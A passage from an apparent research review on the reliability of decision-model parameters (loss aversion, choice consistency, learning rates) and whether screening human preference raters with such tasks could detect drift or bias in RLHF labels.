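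The choice of model matters too. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes earlier work in which λ was hard to recover from the full version of prospect theory. That version values a loss of x at −λx^b. When b is below 1, sensitivity diminishes, so each extra point lost hurts a little less. Losing 10 points is worth −20 with λ = 2 and b = 1, and almost exactly the same with λ = 2.52 and b = 0.9. For any loss between 8 and 12 points, the two formulas differ by less than 3%. Mkrtchian and colleagues used a model without a separate parameter for diminishing sensitivity, so changes in λ were less easily offset by changes in other parameters.

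To calibrate preference labels in the same way, a developer would give each rater pairs of answers that set an answer's merits against its flaws, close to the point where that rater's preference switches. The developer would need to know the values of those merits and flaws, which ordinary labels don't include.

### Fitting both sessions together

Some of the highest reliability figures come from a joint model that fits both sessions at once and directly estimates the correlation between people's underlying parameter values, allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate. In the London data, this model raised the reliability estimate for λ from 0.68 to 0.87 and for the bandit's loss learning rate from 0.63 to 0.85. The estimate for the lapse rate stayed at about zero, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.68.

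Pike and colleagues found a similar rise when they retested 115 Prolific workers on five tasks after two weeks. The average reliability over all parameters was 0.43 with individual estimates and 0.64 with joint models. But in one task, three of the four parameters had an estimated reliability of zero with either method. Schaaf and colleagues also tried joint models and found no improvement in reliability for the bandit task and only a small one for learning from losses in the reversal task.

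A high reliability figure from a joint model means that people probably differ in a stable way, but the λ calculated for one rater in one session may still be inaccurate. A developer who plans to act on that single λ should expect the lower reliability of the individual estimates.

### Choosing between described items

Comparing two descriptions with no stated payoff is closer to what a preference rater does than any of the tasks so far. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) tested 67 people on such choices twice, four weeks apart. The items were short texts describing rewards (such as a chocolate cookie), efforts (walking up five flights of stairs) and punishments (hearing a screeching chalkboard). Participants rated each item, chose between two items of the same kind, and accepted or declined trade-offs,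 such as making an effort for a reward.

The model gave every item a hidden value and used the Bradley–Terry formula with a β parameter for choices between pairs. A person's average value for each kind of item was fairly stable, with an ICC of 0.53 for efforts, 0.57 for punishments and 0.69 for rewards. The model also recovered these averages well from simulated data, with correlations of about 0.9.

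For choices between pairs, the correlation between true and recovered values of β in simulations was 0.04. Jaffré and colleagues expected this because the choices don't determine the scale of the hidden values, and they advise against interpreting these βs. In the London gambling task, β had an ICC of 0.80, but the known payoffs set the scale there. That figure therefore doesn't show how well β could be measured from preference labels alone.

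In another of their tasks, the fatigue parameter was identifiable but still hard to estimate. Participants squeezed a handgrip for money, and the model included their aversion to effort and the extra aversion that fatigue adds over time. With noise-free simulated data, the recovered fatigue parameter correlated at 0.97 with its true value. With realistic noise, the correlation was only about 0.5, because a change in general aversion to effort could partly compensate for a change in fatigue. In real participants, the ICC for fatigue was 0.28.

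### Simple counts are often as reliable

If a parameter and a simple count are equally reliable, a developer needs some other reason to prefer the parameter. In Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task, the share of times a worker repeated a choice after a good result had an ICC of 0.53, and the share of times they switched after a bad result had an ICC of 0.48. Both were more than twice the ICCs for the learning rates. One reason may be that fitting the model involves a trade-off between α and β, which doesn't affect a count of what people did.

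In the London bandit task, the counts and the model's parameters were about equally reliable. Pike and colleagues found the same in general, and in Jaffré and colleagues' study, simple measures were sometimes slightly more reliable than the model's parameters.

The London gambling task is the exception. The share of gambles that a person accepted had an ICC of about 0.6, below all three parameters. But this share is less informative because the task calibrated offers to each person's tipping point. Everyone should therefore accept roughly half of them, and a cautious person and a bold one can have the same share. The share would be more reliable if everyone saw the same offers.

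### What low reliability costs

Measurement error weakens the correlation between two measures. The expected correlation is

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose raters' true λs correlate at 0.5 with how far their labels lean toward cautious answers, and a developer can measure this lean with a reliability of 0.7. If the reliability of λ is 0.2, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.19. The next table also gives the number of raters needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% significance level.

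| Reliability of the parameter | Expected correlation | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 222 |
| 0.42, as for β in the Mechanical Turk bandit | 0.27 | 105 |
| 0.68, as for λ in London | 0.34 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 54 |

A true correlation of 0.5 between a gambling task and a set of preference labels is an optimistic assumption. If it were 0.2, the developer would need about 350 raters at a reliability of 0.8 and about 1,400 at a reliability of 0.2. A small pilot that found no relationship between λ and label bias would then be very weak evidence that there is none.

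Schaaf and colleagues point out that low reliability does less harm when comparing groups. A developer could give half the raters one set of guidelines and half another, then compare the average λ in each group. Errors in the individual estimates would largely average out.

Errors in estimating λ don't average out when a developer wants to pick out individual raters. Suppose the developer flags the tenth of raters with the highest estimated λ, hoping to find the tenth whose labels lean furthest toward caution. If λ and the lean are both normally distributed with a true correlation of 0.5, and λ has a reliability of 0.2, then 18% of the flagged raters would be in the most cautious tenth, compared with 10% if raters were picked at random. With a reliability of 0.8, the share would be 29%, so about seven in ten flagged raters would still be the wrong ones. Even a perfect measurement of λ would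 raise the share only to 32%, because λ and the lean are only moderately correlated.

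## Twelve weeks of testing and the problem of changing raters

Schurr and colleagues tested people every week for three months to see how fitted parameters change over time. They recruited 141 workers on Mechanical Turk, of whom 90 attended often enough to stay in the analysis. Each week the workers did seven short tasks, spread over three days, and answered questions about their mood, sleep and health. The tasks ranged from judging which way a cloud of dots was moving to choosing between lottery tickets. The fitted models had 19 parameters in all.

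The ICCs ran from 0.45 to 0.99. (The paper gives the lowest as 0.49, but two of the values it reports are lower.) Both extremes came from the Go/No-go task, in which people learn from wins and losses whether to press a key or hold back for each picture. The parameter for how much rewards and punishments count, which works like β, had an ICC of 0.99, and the learning rate (α) had one of 0.90. The lapse rate, which would best identify careless raters, was again the least stable parameter, at 0.45. Because reliability varied this much within one task, a developer can't call a whole task reliable or unreliable.

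These figures exclude some of the people who would interest a developer most. Schurr and colleagues left out 24 people who never learned the Go/No-go task. They also excluded 32 people from the lottery analysis for choosing the same kind of ticket more than 80% of the time, which for all 32 was the safe one. Fitting them with everyone else had made the estimation fail. The lottery tickets offered only gains, so the task measured attitude to risk, and none of the 19 parameters was a loss sensitivity (λ).

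### Practice, mood and noise

To find out why the parameters changed, Schurr and colleagues fitted a dynamic model, which splits each person's value in week t into parts:

value = baseline + practice × (1 − t^(−b)) + mood + noise

The practice term starts at zero and levels off at a speed set by b. With b = 1, half of the eventual change has happened by the second week, three-quarters by the fourth and 92% by the twelfth. The mood term uses the survey answers, reduced to how positive and how excited the person felt that day. The noise term covers any remaining variation.

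The researchers added up how much each part varied over the weeks, and the last column of the table gives practice's share of that total.

| Task | Parameter | ICC | Share due to practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go/No-go | Size of rewards and punishments | 0.99 | 51% |
| Go/No-go | Learning rate (α) | 0.90 | no clear effect |
| Go/No-go | Lapse rate (ξ) | 0.45 | no clear effect |
| Lottery | Risk attitude | 0.95 | 51% |
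| Lottery | Choice consistency (β) | 0.90 | 32% |
| Two-armed bandit | Weight on difference in value | 0.49 | 43% |
| Two-armed bandit | Weight on relative uncertainty | 0.61 | 29% |
| Two-armed bandit | Weight on total uncertainty | 0.62 | 48% |

Practice affected almost every parameter. People came to choose between lottery tickets more consistently and took more risks, even though there was no right answer. In the bandit task, their choices gradually came to depend more on which machine seemed to pay better. The effect of uncertainty on their choices jumped between the first and second sessions, then fluctuated. Excluding the first session did not remove the practice effects, so they did not come only from people working out the instructions.

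A parameter can change a lot with practice and still have an ICC of 0.99 if people differ enormously from one another. Suppose one person's value rises from 20 to 25 and another's from 4 to 5. Both values have risen by a quarter, but the two people are still easy to tell apart.

Mood had a detectable effect on three parameters, all related to how random people's choices are. On better days, people chose more randomly between money now and money later but responded less randomly in Go/No-go, so a developer couldn't use one rule to correct β for a rater's mood. For most parameters, much of the change was noise, which may include causes the survey didn't ask about.

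### How much of the stability comes from the fit

These ICCs are higher than most in the literature, and Schurr and colleagues suspect their fitting method is why. Their main fit nests sessions within people, so it pulls each weekly estimate toward that person's average and each person's average toward the group's. When they removed the personal averages and pulled every weekly estimate directly toward the group average, the ICCs of all 19 parameters fell, most to below 0.5.

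A small example shows why. Ana and Ben each take a test twice, and the fit moves every estimate halfway toward an average.

| Estimates | Ana | Ben | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | 4, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.33 |
| Pulled toward each person's average | 3.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Pulled toward the group average | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.33 |

Pulling the estimates toward each rater's own average halves the change between sessions but leaves Ana and Ben as far apart as before, so the ICC rises. Pulling them toward the group average instead halves both the change between sessions and the gap between Ana and Ben, so the ICC stays the same. Neither rater's behavior differs across the three rows.

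Nesting is reasonable when a researcher has twelve weeks of data, because a person's other weeks help estimate this one. A developer who tests each rater once has no personal average to pull estimates toward, so the lower ICCs are the better guide. Accuracy and reaction time mostly had ICCs between 0.5 and 0.75. In every task at least one model parameter did better, but this comparison also needs care because nesting helped only the parameters.

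Schurr and colleagues also simulated 90 people whose parameters never changed, and the nested fit gave them nearly perfect ICCs. They conclude that the lower ICCs for real people reflect real change rather than too few trials. But as in Schaaf and colleagues' simulation, the same gap could appear if the model describes some real people badly.

### Learning the test itself

Some of the change comes from people figuring out the test. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, 103 workers played a version in which they decided whether to repair robots on a conveyor belt. They were right 85% of the time on the first day and nearly always right three days later. Their average sensitivity to outcomes almost tripled over those three days, then leveled off. The researchers suspect players had noticed that every robot that needed repair had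 a counterpart that didn't, so they could work out some answers by elimination.

People's ranking on outcome sensitivity changed little between sessions, with correlations of 0.90 for rewards and 0.97 for punishments. A developer who ranked raters on this parameter would get similar lists in both sessions, but a fixed cutoff chosen in the first session would be badly wrong by the second. Rankings on other parameters were much less stable, with correlations of 0.40 for both the learning rate from rewards and the bias toward pressing when a reward is at stake, and 0.47 for the bias toward holding back when a loss is possible.

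A second experiment, with 110 new workers, used 24 robots instead of 8, showed each one for about 10 turns instead of 30, and no longer guaranteed that every type would appear in each batch. Players could no longer rely on elimination, and their accuracy was 21 percentage points lower. The correlation rose to 0.85 for the learning rate from rewards, 0.71 for the bias toward pressing and 0.69 for the bias toward holding back. The redesign reduced the practice effects but did not remove them, and the learning rate from punishments changed more with practice than in the first experiment. The researchers recommend a familiarization session before the measured session. The correlations also come from a model that pools information across sessions, so estimates from a single session would be less reliable.

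One warm-up may not be enough. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues, 2023) analyzed data from 384 people who played a game about finding the better of two medicines. Each player completed 10 to 31 runs of 150 choices. As players gained experience, they reacted less to single losses and chose more consistently. Results from a single run became more typical of the player until about the seventh run, after roughly 1,000 choices.

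Neuser and colleagues fitted every run separately, which is close to what a one-time test would give. The ICC was 0.23 for the learning rate for wins, 0.53 for the learning rate for losses and 0.34 for β. Players' reports of how stressed they felt had an ICC of 0.46, so a learning rate from one run was about as stable as a stress rating, or less stable. The learning rate for wins was also harder to recover from simulated data (a correlation of 0.76, against 0.94 for losses), which explains part of its low ICC.

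Averaging several runs helps. If one run has reliability ρ, the average of k runs has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A developer would need 4 runs to reach 0.8 for learning from losses and 14 runs (2,100 choices) for learning from wins. This formula assumes that a person's runs vary randomly around a fixed value, which isn't true while the person is still improving. Neuser and colleagues warn that pulling runs toward an average can also erase real changes. A developer trying to detect a rater's bad days would want to keep those changes.

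### Strain that many raters share

Practice and mood affect each person separately. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with changes that happen to many raters at once. They propose that long exposure to stressful conditions makes raters favor responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If s is the rater's state, the average that the reward model fits is:

P(A over B) = average over s of σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

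Suppose rested raters value A half a point above B and choose it 62% of the time, but the same raters under strain value A one point below B and choose it 27% of the time. If they make a fifth of their labels under strain, A's overall share is 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 27%, or 55%. All these raters would pass a screening test taken while rested.

Shared conditions make such a shift harder to notice. Raters often work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material, so their preferences may change in the same way. They would still agree with one another, so measuring agreement would not reveal the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could carry over from other work, such as moderating violent content, or come from the preference task itself when prompts concern abuse or self-harm.

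They make five predictions:

- The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating responses.
- Models trained on such labels show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected models spend more of the response validating feelings relative to suggesting ways to cope or get help.
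- On prompts at the edge of safety rules, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to engage supportively instead of giving a stock refusal.

Only the prediction about exposure concerns raters directly, and testing it requires company records. A company could produce much of what is described in the other four predictions by deliberately training a model to be warm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the guidelines.

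So far this is a hypothesis and an audit plan, with no measured shift in any rater. The cited evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. The planned pilot would compare three versions of one open model on 200 prompts to see whether the measures of emotional style work. It can't test how strain affects people, partly because another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for the open model's training.

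### Drift in real labels

Detecting drift requires the same rater to judge the same responses on different occasions. Widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does include them. In that study, people compared two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten people judged some of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

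This much inconsistency could arise even if no one's preferences changed. A rater who picks the answer they like better 80% of the time, with independent slips on each occasion, would give the same label twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Repeating some pairs on the same day would help separate slips from drift. If raters were no more consistent within a day than across three days, slips would be the simpler explanation.

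The largest study of repeated choices, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. People changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to each person's choices in each session agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Models trained on the least stable people's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the most stable people's choices.

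Many of the more stable people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether these people were tired and taking shortcuts or had settled on what mattered to them. A developer would have the same trouble interpreting a rater who paid more and more attention to length.

Other evidence, from labels that aren't preferences, suggests that drift can happen at several speeds. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes workers who each labeled 200 images. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered, while passing 8 of 10 attention checks. The researchers chose these workers from a pool of 2,571 because their accuracy drifted, so the examples don't show how common such drift is.

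Labels can also jump from one day to another. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether contrasting phrases in research papers were annoying. One marked 5.6% of recent examples as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a batch labeled on a different day, with no trend within either batch. When this annotator unknowingly relabeled 80 items, two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which is too few changes to establish a drift.

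Annotators may agree less over longer periods. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students also more often gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were paying less attention. Working faster didn't explain the fall, since they sped up most while agreement was still high.

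Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the longer gaps to exams and deadlines. The near-perfect agreement might also mean that the students conferred, although the software hid each student's labels from the others. In that case, the early batches were less independent, and the later ones weren't necessarily worse.

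*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a more reassuring result. OpenAI's researchers worried about "labeler drift", so in most batches they included the same kind of comparison, between a baseline model's summary and a reference summary. The share of raters who preferred one over the other stayed roughly constant. This check can detect a shift that all raters share, which agreement between raters can't, but only if the shift affects that comparison. It would also miss equal shifts in opposite directions, since they would cancel out.

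*PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the descriptions they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing their old answers may have encouraged people to agree. People can also hold steady views about what they want but apply them inconsistently to particular responses.

### What one screening session would miss

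If a developer gave each new rater a 50-item test and fitted β and λ to the answers, the image labeler who was nearly perfect for 120 images would pass easily. A rater still learning the task might fail, then become consistent within a week. Testing raters after some practice would fix this, and testing them again late in a shift would help detect those whose accuracy drops as they work.

Neither would help much with a shift that all raters share if the developer only compared raters with one another. If strain raised everyone's λ by the same amount, their ranking wouldn't change. The developer would need a fixed reference, such as the comparisons that OpenAI's researchers repeated, with pairs chosen to reveal the suspected bias.

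Such checks require far fewer comparisons from each rater in a pool than from one rater tested alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often raters pick the more cautious response, a developer would need about 390 reference comparisons before the change and 390 after it. With 100 raters who judge independently, that is about four comparisons per rater in each period. To detect the same rise in a single rater, the developer would need all 390 from that person in each period.

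## Whether parameters carry over from one task to another

A developer who screens raters with a gambling or bandit task uses their behavior on that task to predict how they will label preferences. A direct test would give the same people a decision task and a set of preference comparisons, then check whether the parameters fitted to the decision task predict their labels. A limited literature search found no study that did this.

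The closest work is *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which used mouse tracking to record how people read a prompt and two responses before choosing between them. People reread a response in about half of the comparisons, most often the one they ended up choosing. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, and long reading times with lower agreement, perhaps because hard pairs take longer. These measures come from the labeling itself, so they can't show whether a separate test would predict labels. But they are another set of simple statistics that a fitted parameter would have to outperform.

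Without direct evidence from preference labeling, the best guide is how well parameters carry over between laboratory tasks. Two learning games resemble each other far more than either resembles comparing chatbot answers, so a parameter that changes from one game to the next is unlikely to carry over to labeling.

### Three learning games

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 play three learning games in a single session. They excluded players who did too badly in any game.

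- In the butterfly game, players learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. The right flower paid off 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%.
- In the box game, one of two boxes gave a gold coin 75% of the time and the other never did. The good box changed without warning.
- In the button game, players learned which of three buttons went with each of two to five pictures. The right button always paid off and the wrong ones never did.

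The same people got very different average values in each game.

| Parameter | Butterfly game | Box game | Button game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from good outcomes | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate from bad outcomes | set to 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Temperature (1/β) | 0.095 | 0.33 | measured differently |

These values varied more between games than between players of the same game. In the box game, players had to keep up with the changes, so it made sense to learn quickly and to try both boxes sometimes.

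Players could still have ranked in the same order across games, with the fastest learner in one also the fastest in another. Eckstein and colleagues tested this by predicting each parameter from its counterpart in another game, after controlling for age. In the next table, 0 means that a player's parameter in one game did not help predict their relative position in the other.

| Parameter | Butterfly and box | Butterfly and button | Box and button |
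|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of choices | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning from good outcomes | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning from bad outcomes | – | – | −0.12 |

Only the positive values in the first two columns were statistically significant. The butterfly game had more in common with each of the other games than those games had with each other, so parameters carried over only between fairly similar games.

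Measurement error can't explain all of this. Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who used the same parameters in every game, and fitted the simulated data in the same way as the real data. For the simulated players, each parameter fitted in one game predicted the same parameter in every other game. For real players, the predictions were significantly weaker in most comparisons. The exceptions were learning from good outcomes between the butterfly and box games, and randomness between the butterfly and button games.

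The rate at which players learned from bad outcomes carried over least well, probably because the two games called for different responses to them. In the button game, a missing reward proved that the button was wrong, so players were right to drop it at once. In the box game, the right box was empty a quarter of the time, so reacting strongly to one empty box was a mistake. Players who learned quickly from bad outcomes tended to do well in the button game and badly in the box game. A developer who screened raters for this parameter would therefore prefer different people depending on the game.

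### Agreement between tasks without a shared process

Eckstein and colleagues distinguish a parameter that generalizes, meaning that a person has the same value in different tasks, from one that isolates a particular mental process. A parameter can partly generalize without isolating a process. For example, tired players might choose randomly in every game, even if the cause is losing track of butterflies in one game and boredom with boxes in another.

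The randomness parameters from the box and button games each partly predicted the randomness parameter in the butterfly game. The two together predicted it better than either alone, so they seem to have measured partly different things. Other parameters also predicted it, including a player's tendency to repeat choices in the box game.

The learning rate from good outcomes was even harder to interpret. When the researchers used all of the box game's parameters to predict this rate in the butterfly game, every parameter helped except the box game's own learning rate from good outcomes. Memory parameters from the button game also helped, so the butterfly game's "learning rate" probably partly reflected memory.

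The link between parameters and behavior was more consistent. In both the box and button games, for instance, people with a low learning rate from bad outcomes tended to repeat a choice after it failed. A fitted parameter may therefore describe someone's behavior in one game quite well, yet change when another game rewards different behavior. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate".

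### The best case for a shared β

The strongest evidence for carry-over between tasks concerns choice consistency. In *Decision-making ability, psychopathology, and brain connectivity*, Moutoussis, Garzón and colleagues (2021) gave seven decision tasks to 830 people aged 14 to 24 and extracted 32 measures. They then looked for hidden factors that would make several measures rise and fall together.

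Moutoussis and colleagues found four factors, but only one, which they call "decision acuity", drew on several tasks. People who scored highly on it chose less randomly in four tasks, including gambles and learning games, and tended to learn faster. When 571 participants repeated the tasks about 18 months later, their scores correlated at 0.68 with the earlier ones, not far below the 0.77 for IQ. Some people therefore seem to choose more consistently than others across tasks and over long periods.

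A single task measures this ability poorly. For 22 of the 32 measures, the four factors together explained less than 20% of the differences between people. If a common factor explains 20% of the variance in each of two measures and they share nothing else, the measures will correlate at 0.2. That is close to the correlation Eckstein and colleagues found for randomness in their related games.

A developer would need several tasks to measure decision acuity well, and an ordinary ability test might provide much of the same information. Age and scores on vocabulary and reasoning tests explained 31% of the differences in acuity. Acuity predicted how many points people won after allowing for IQ, but those points came from the same tasks used to measure acuity, so this doesn't show that it would predict performance at other work.

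### Caution in one task and another

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of attitudes to risk in more kinds of task. In a daylong session, 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin completed 39 measures. Nine came from behavioral tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a virtual balloon. Another 22 came from questionnaires about attitudes, and eight from reports of real activities such as smoking and gambling.

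| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two behavioral measures | 0.08 |
| Two questionnaire measures | 0.20 |
| Two measures of real activities | 0.18 |
| Questionnaire and behavioral | 0.06 |
| Questionnaire and real activity | 0.13 |
| Behavioral and real activity | 0.03 |

When the researchers ranked people by their average position across the behavioral measures, the ranking looked almost random. A study would need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08.

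Part of the problem is that the behavioral measures were less reliable, with an average retest correlation of 0.46 over six months, against 0.68 for the questionnaires. Dividing the average correlations between measures by these figures roughly corrects for measurement error and raises them to 0.17 for behavioral measures and 0.29 for questionnaires. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair separately, and the gap between behavioral measures and the other measures remained. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* later found that behavioral measures of risk preference were even less stable than people's reports of their emotions.

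Frey and colleagues also found a general factor of risk preference, with a retest correlation of 0.85. It explained much of the variation in many questionnaire and activity measures but almost none in the behavioral ones. The questionnaire and activity measures may agree partly because of how people habitually describe themselves, since both were self-reported. The lottery tasks shared a narrower factor, so a person's choices in one kind of lottery can help predict their choices in another.

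Most of these behavioral measures counted risky choices, which can mix loss sensitivity (λ) with risk aversion. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) measured loss aversion more directly, in surveys of 4,000 US adults. The first measure was a λ fitted to ten choices selected for each person. The second was the largest possible loss people would accept in exchange for an equal chance of a fixed gain. These two correlated at 0.49 after correction for measurement error. The third was the sure amount people considered as good as an even chance of winning or losing the same sum. It correlated at only 0.20 with the fitted λ and 0.13 with the acceptable loss, although all three measures used the same currency.

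Chapman and colleagues also tested whether loss aversion carries over from gambling to trading. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. In these surveys, respondents asked on average for 90% of a lottery ticket's expected value when selling it and offered 68% when buying. A popular explanation for this gap is loss aversion, since sellers see parting with the ticket as a loss. If that is right, people with a high λ should show a larger gap, but none of the three measures predicted it.

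The evidence on trading is mixed, however. Chapman and colleagues cite a German study that found a positive correlation using a physical object, and an earlier study of students that found one using lotteries. Their own data, though noisy, weakly suggest a correlation among people in the top 5% to 10% on a cognitive test. Whether λ carries over may therefore depend partly on who is being studied.

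### How the offers change λ

The agreement may be weak partly because people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have seen recently. According to a theory called decision by sampling, a loss feels large if it is bigger than most other recent losses, and the same is true of gains.

Suppose an experiment offers gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20. A $20 gain is halfway up the range of gains, and a $10 loss is halfway up the range of losses. If people judge amounts by rank, the two feel equally large, and people are equally willing to accept or reject a gamble that wins $20 or loses $10. The fitted λ is then 2, even though nobody had a special dislike of losses before the experiment.

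In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2014) tested this by randomly assigning people to different ranges. They analyzed 323 people in an online experiment, 382 in an exact repeat, and 82 in a laboratory version with real money.

| Largest gain and loss | Predicted λ | Online | Online repeat | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 and $20 | 2 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
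| $20 and $20 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | – |
| $40 and $40 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| $20 and $40 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Loss aversion vanished online when the ranges were equal, but it reversed much less than the theory predicted when losses had the wider range. In another experiment, with gains of up to $20 and losses of up to $60, the median λ was 1.01 instead of the predicted one-third. *Losing my loss aversion* reproduced the range effect and also found a weaker reversal. This may be because people bring to the experiment memories of everyday life, where small losses are more common than small gains.

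### The dispute over the range effect

André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, object that Walasek and Stewart estimated λ from different gambles in each condition. When André and de Langhe analyzed only the gambles that appeared in every condition, the differences in λ disappeared.

Different gambles can produce different estimates of λ even if a person's preferences never change. Suppose someone values every amount at its square root and weights gains and losses equally, so that their true λ is 1. For a gamble that wins $20 or loses $10, an extra dollar adds about 0.11 to the value of the gain but about 0.16 to the size of the loss. Fitting a formula that counts every dollar equally would therefore give a λ of about 1.4, which looks like loss aversion. If the gamble instead won $10 or lost $20, the estimate would be about 0.7.

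Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) agree in their reply, *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, that comparing λ across different gambles was a mistake. But they note that people accepted the shared gambles at very different rates across conditions, as decision by sampling predicts. They can't tell whether the range changed people's sensitivity to losses or their general willingness to gamble, because estimates of the two trade off against each other.

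In *How (Not) to Test Theory With Data*, André and de Langhe (2021) answer that a flawed experiment needs fixing and that the reply adds nothing new about where loss aversion comes from. Walasek and Stewart had already tried another design in *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses* (2018), keeping the ranges constant and changing how often large and small amounts appeared. This had a small but robust effect on how often people accepted gambles.

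The more worrying result for a developer comes from Walasek and colleagues, who used a large set of gambling choices that someone else had collected. They split the choices randomly in half and estimated each person's λ from each half. People's ranks in one half were unrelated to their ranks in the other. Random variation in people's choices explained some of this, but the difference in gambles between the halves explained much more. They conclude that estimating λ from such choices is futile.

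That seems too strong as a claim about every gambling task, since λ was reliable when Mkrtchian and colleagues retested people in London. But they did the same kind of task in both sessions, with offers matched to their own break-even points. If the range of offers affects choices, this matching could itself help keep a person's λ stable. The London result therefore shows that λ can be repeatable within one carefully designed task, but doesn't show whether it would stay stable if the gambles changed.

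### What β would have to share with labeling

Only a rater's rank on β could carry over from the slot-machine task to labeling, because we can estimate the ratios between raters' βs from preference labels, but not their absolute size. The ranks would match only if the same things made raters inconsistent in both tasks. Poor concentration or lack of effort could affect both, but not knowing the topic of a prompt would make labels less consistent without affecting choices between slot machines.

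The results on decision acuity make a modest relationship plausible. Suppose β in a game correlates with consistency in labeling at 0.28, the best figure for randomness in Eckstein and colleagues' games. If a developer flagged the least consistent tenth of players, about 21% of them would be among the least consistent tenth of labelers, compared with 10% by chance. Even then, the developer would have found raters who make random errors, not necessarily raters who push labels in one direction.

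### What λ would have to share with labeling

λ would carry over only if raters weighed a text's flaws against its merits as they weigh lost money against winnings, and used a similar reference point to separate gains from losses. In a money gamble, that point is zero, and everyone can see the amounts. A pair of chatbot answers has no zero point or visible amounts, so what counts as a loss depends on what the rater compares the answers with.

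In the orchid example, response A has 3 points of merit and 1.5 of flaws, while B has 1 point of merit and no flaws. A rater with λ = 2 could prefer either one, depending on the reference point.

| Reference point | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer at all | 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0 | 1 | B |
| Response B | 2 − 2 × 1.5 = −1 | 0 | B |
| Response A | 0 | 1.5 − 2 × 2 = −2.5 | A |
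| An ideal answer with 4 points of merit | −2 × (1 + 1.5) = −5 | −2 × 3 = −6 | A |

If the rater measures both responses against an ideal answer, both count as losses. A higher λ then widens A's lead but never reverses it, so λ acts like β. If the rater uses whichever response they read first as the reference point, loss aversion would make them favor that response. A developer could check for this by showing each pair in one order to some raters and in the reverse order to others.

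The mix of responses could also affect whether a λ fitted to one batch of answers is right for the next. If merits in a batch run up to 4 points and flaws up to 2, a 1-point flaw ranks as high among flaws as a 2-point merit does among merits. In another batch with flaws of up to 4 points, the same flaw would rank lower and might bother raters less. The evidence for this effect involves money, and it may not hold for text.

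The best argument for a λ shared across tasks is that two of Chapman and colleagues' measures correlated at 0.49 and that Frey and colleagues' lottery tasks shared a factor, but both results involve choices about money. The general factor of risk preference covers more areas of life, but it comes mainly from questionnaires, so it is a better reason to ask raters about their attitudes to risk than to fit λ to their gambles.

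### What α would have to share with labeling

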